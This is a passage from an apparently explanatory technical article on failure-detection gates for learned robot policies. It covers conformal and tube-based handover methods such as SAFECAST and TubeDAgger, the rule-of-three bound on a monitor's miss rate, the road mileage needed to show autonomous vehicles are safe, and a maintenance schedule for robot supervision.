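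The targets were modest, however, at 35 to 80 percent. In the hardest task group, the same policy requested help on 66 percent of its decisions and still succeeded in only 43 percent of runs. The expert was another trained policy, not a person. Thousands of calibration runs per update are impractical on a physical robot, so a builder could test only one or two thresholds and would have to accept a looser guarantee.

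### Calibrating on altered scenes

A builder can also prepare the gate for changes before they happen. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) builds on SAFE, an existing detector that uses a small network to predict failure from the policy's internal state. The detector raises an alarm when the prediction crosses a conformal threshold that varies over the run. The researchers run the policy again with extra objects on the table, cluttered backgrounds and reworded instructions, then use these runs to train the small network and set the threshold.

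The detectors were tested under changes such as new objects and different lighting. The table shows each detector's F1 score, averaged over nine threshold settings, and includes a trivial detector that predicts failure for every run.

| Policy | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π₀, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
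| π₀-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST was better than SAFE in every row, but for π₀ on the real robot both were worse than always predicting failure. Always predicting failure does well there because about 58 percent of the runs failed, as its F1 of 0.73 implies. It would be useless as a gate, since it never lets the robot act. But SAFECAST's lower score shows that it is far from reliable on that robot, where its calibration set contained only 23 successful runs.

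Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may do worse under changes their altered scenes do not cover, and that the method does not restore the formal conformal guarantee. They did not test ensemble disagreement, but the same preparation could work for it, because successful runs in altered scenes would show how high disagreement can rise without harm.

### A gate that does not use uncertainty

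Retraining can't shift a gate that was fixed before training began. Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, build one from the expert's own runs. For each moment t of the task, a program computes an ellipsoid that contains the states the expert is likely to be in at that moment. Together, the ellipsoids form a tube through time. The expert takes over when

‖Aₜ(sₜ − cₜ)‖ > β₊ · rₜ

where sₜ is the current state, cₜ the center of the ellipsoid, Aₜ a matrix that describes its shape, and rₜ its radius. The policy gets control back only when the left side falls below a smaller multiple of the radius, β₋ · rₜ. Neither condition depends on the policy, so both keep their meaning after every update.

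Lemmel and colleagues compared how many times control switched between the policy and the expert before the policy could solve the task alone. They simulated all the tasks and used trained programs as experts.

| Task | LazyDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | TubeDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walker | 242 | 220 | 187 |
| Two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) | 536 | 109 | 84 |
| Pendulum | 1,426 | 284 | 32 |

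TubeDAgger needed the fewest switches in each of these tasks, but its final policy for the runner scored 15 percent lower than EnsembleDAgger's. The method also needs more tuning than its paper suggests. In one version, the runner's reward was 7,338 with limits of 0.5 and 0.8 times the radius, but −340 with limits of 0.9 and 1.

The gate needs an estimate of how far the task has progressed. Otherwise, if a car waits ten seconds at a traffic light, the program will compare its position with where the expert was ten seconds further along. The width of the tube around the expert's path also matters, because a narrow tube never lets the policy leave that path and a wide one lets it go wrong. Most importantly, the tube still measures closeness to what the expert did. It avoids the shifting scale of doubt, but it does not flag a doorway with no room for error, because the doorway lies in the middle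 of the tube. Neither the tube nor the threshold on doubt catches a hazard that the sensors do not show.

### What a test without misses supports

After all these changes, a builder needs to know what a new test allows them to claim. Suppose the gate's true miss rate is m, and the test contains n independent runs that fail. The chance that the gate catches all of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

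(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so

m ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a monitor misses none of 30 failing runs, its true miss rate could still be as high as 10 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent requires 300 failing runs with no misses. With one miss in 30, the limit rises to about 15 percent. In the stove test, where the monitor missed 3 of 11 failures, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 6 to 61 percent.

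The 10 percent limit also depends on the mix of failures in the test. If the 30 runs consist of six for each of five causes, the limit applies only to that mix. For any one cause, six runs without a miss support a limit of only 39 percent.

The same rule explains why road testing alone can't establish that a car is safe. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a fatality, a figure Zhao, Salako and colleagues quote from an earlier study. They show that well-founded prior knowledge can reduce the number of miles needed. A developer who starts out 90 percent confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million miles to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is at least as safe as a human driver. A developer who starts out 10 percent confident needs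 476 million.

This evidence counts for less once the developer updates the car. If the developer changes the car after the 69 million miles and is 99 percent confident that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80 percent confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than for the first version, because the strong prior belief applied only to the old version.

### A maintenance schedule

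The intervals in this schedule are a reasonable starting point for a robot arm or a slow vehicle, but a builder should shorten them if failures can injure people.

| When | What to do | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | Record the version of the networks, the doubt, any alarm and the outcome | Comparing doubt values from different ensembles |
| Every week | Watch a random sample of complete runs, and let the policy continue after a random tenth of alarms where this is safe | Misses and false alarms that the gate hides |
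| Every month | Test supervisors with unannounced, harmless faults | Loss of attention or skill |
| After any change to the networks, stored demonstrations, cameras or software | Return to full supervision, discard the old threshold and set a new one from at least 20 fresh successful runs | A shift in the scale of doubt |
| Before ending full supervision | Test the gate on at least 30 fresh failures | A miss rate above 10 percent, if it catches them all |
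| Before work in a new place | Repeat both steps there, and alter each input in turn | Blind spots and harmless novelty |
| After every missed failure | Find the cause before changing the threshold | Lowering the threshold when doubt never rose |

A builder can also keep recordings of past failures out of the training data and run each new ensemble on them. This takes minutes and shows whether the ensemble's uncertainty has dropped in situations known to be dangerous. The builder still needs recordings of new failures, because the new policy may fail in different ways.

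Collecting the 30 failures takes the most time. A policy that fails in 5 percent of its runs needs about 600 runs to produce them, or 20 hours at two minutes each. A team that retrains every night can't repeat this for each version, so it should release updates less often and test each one properly. Causing failures deliberately is faster, but the result then applies only to the kinds of failure the team thought of.
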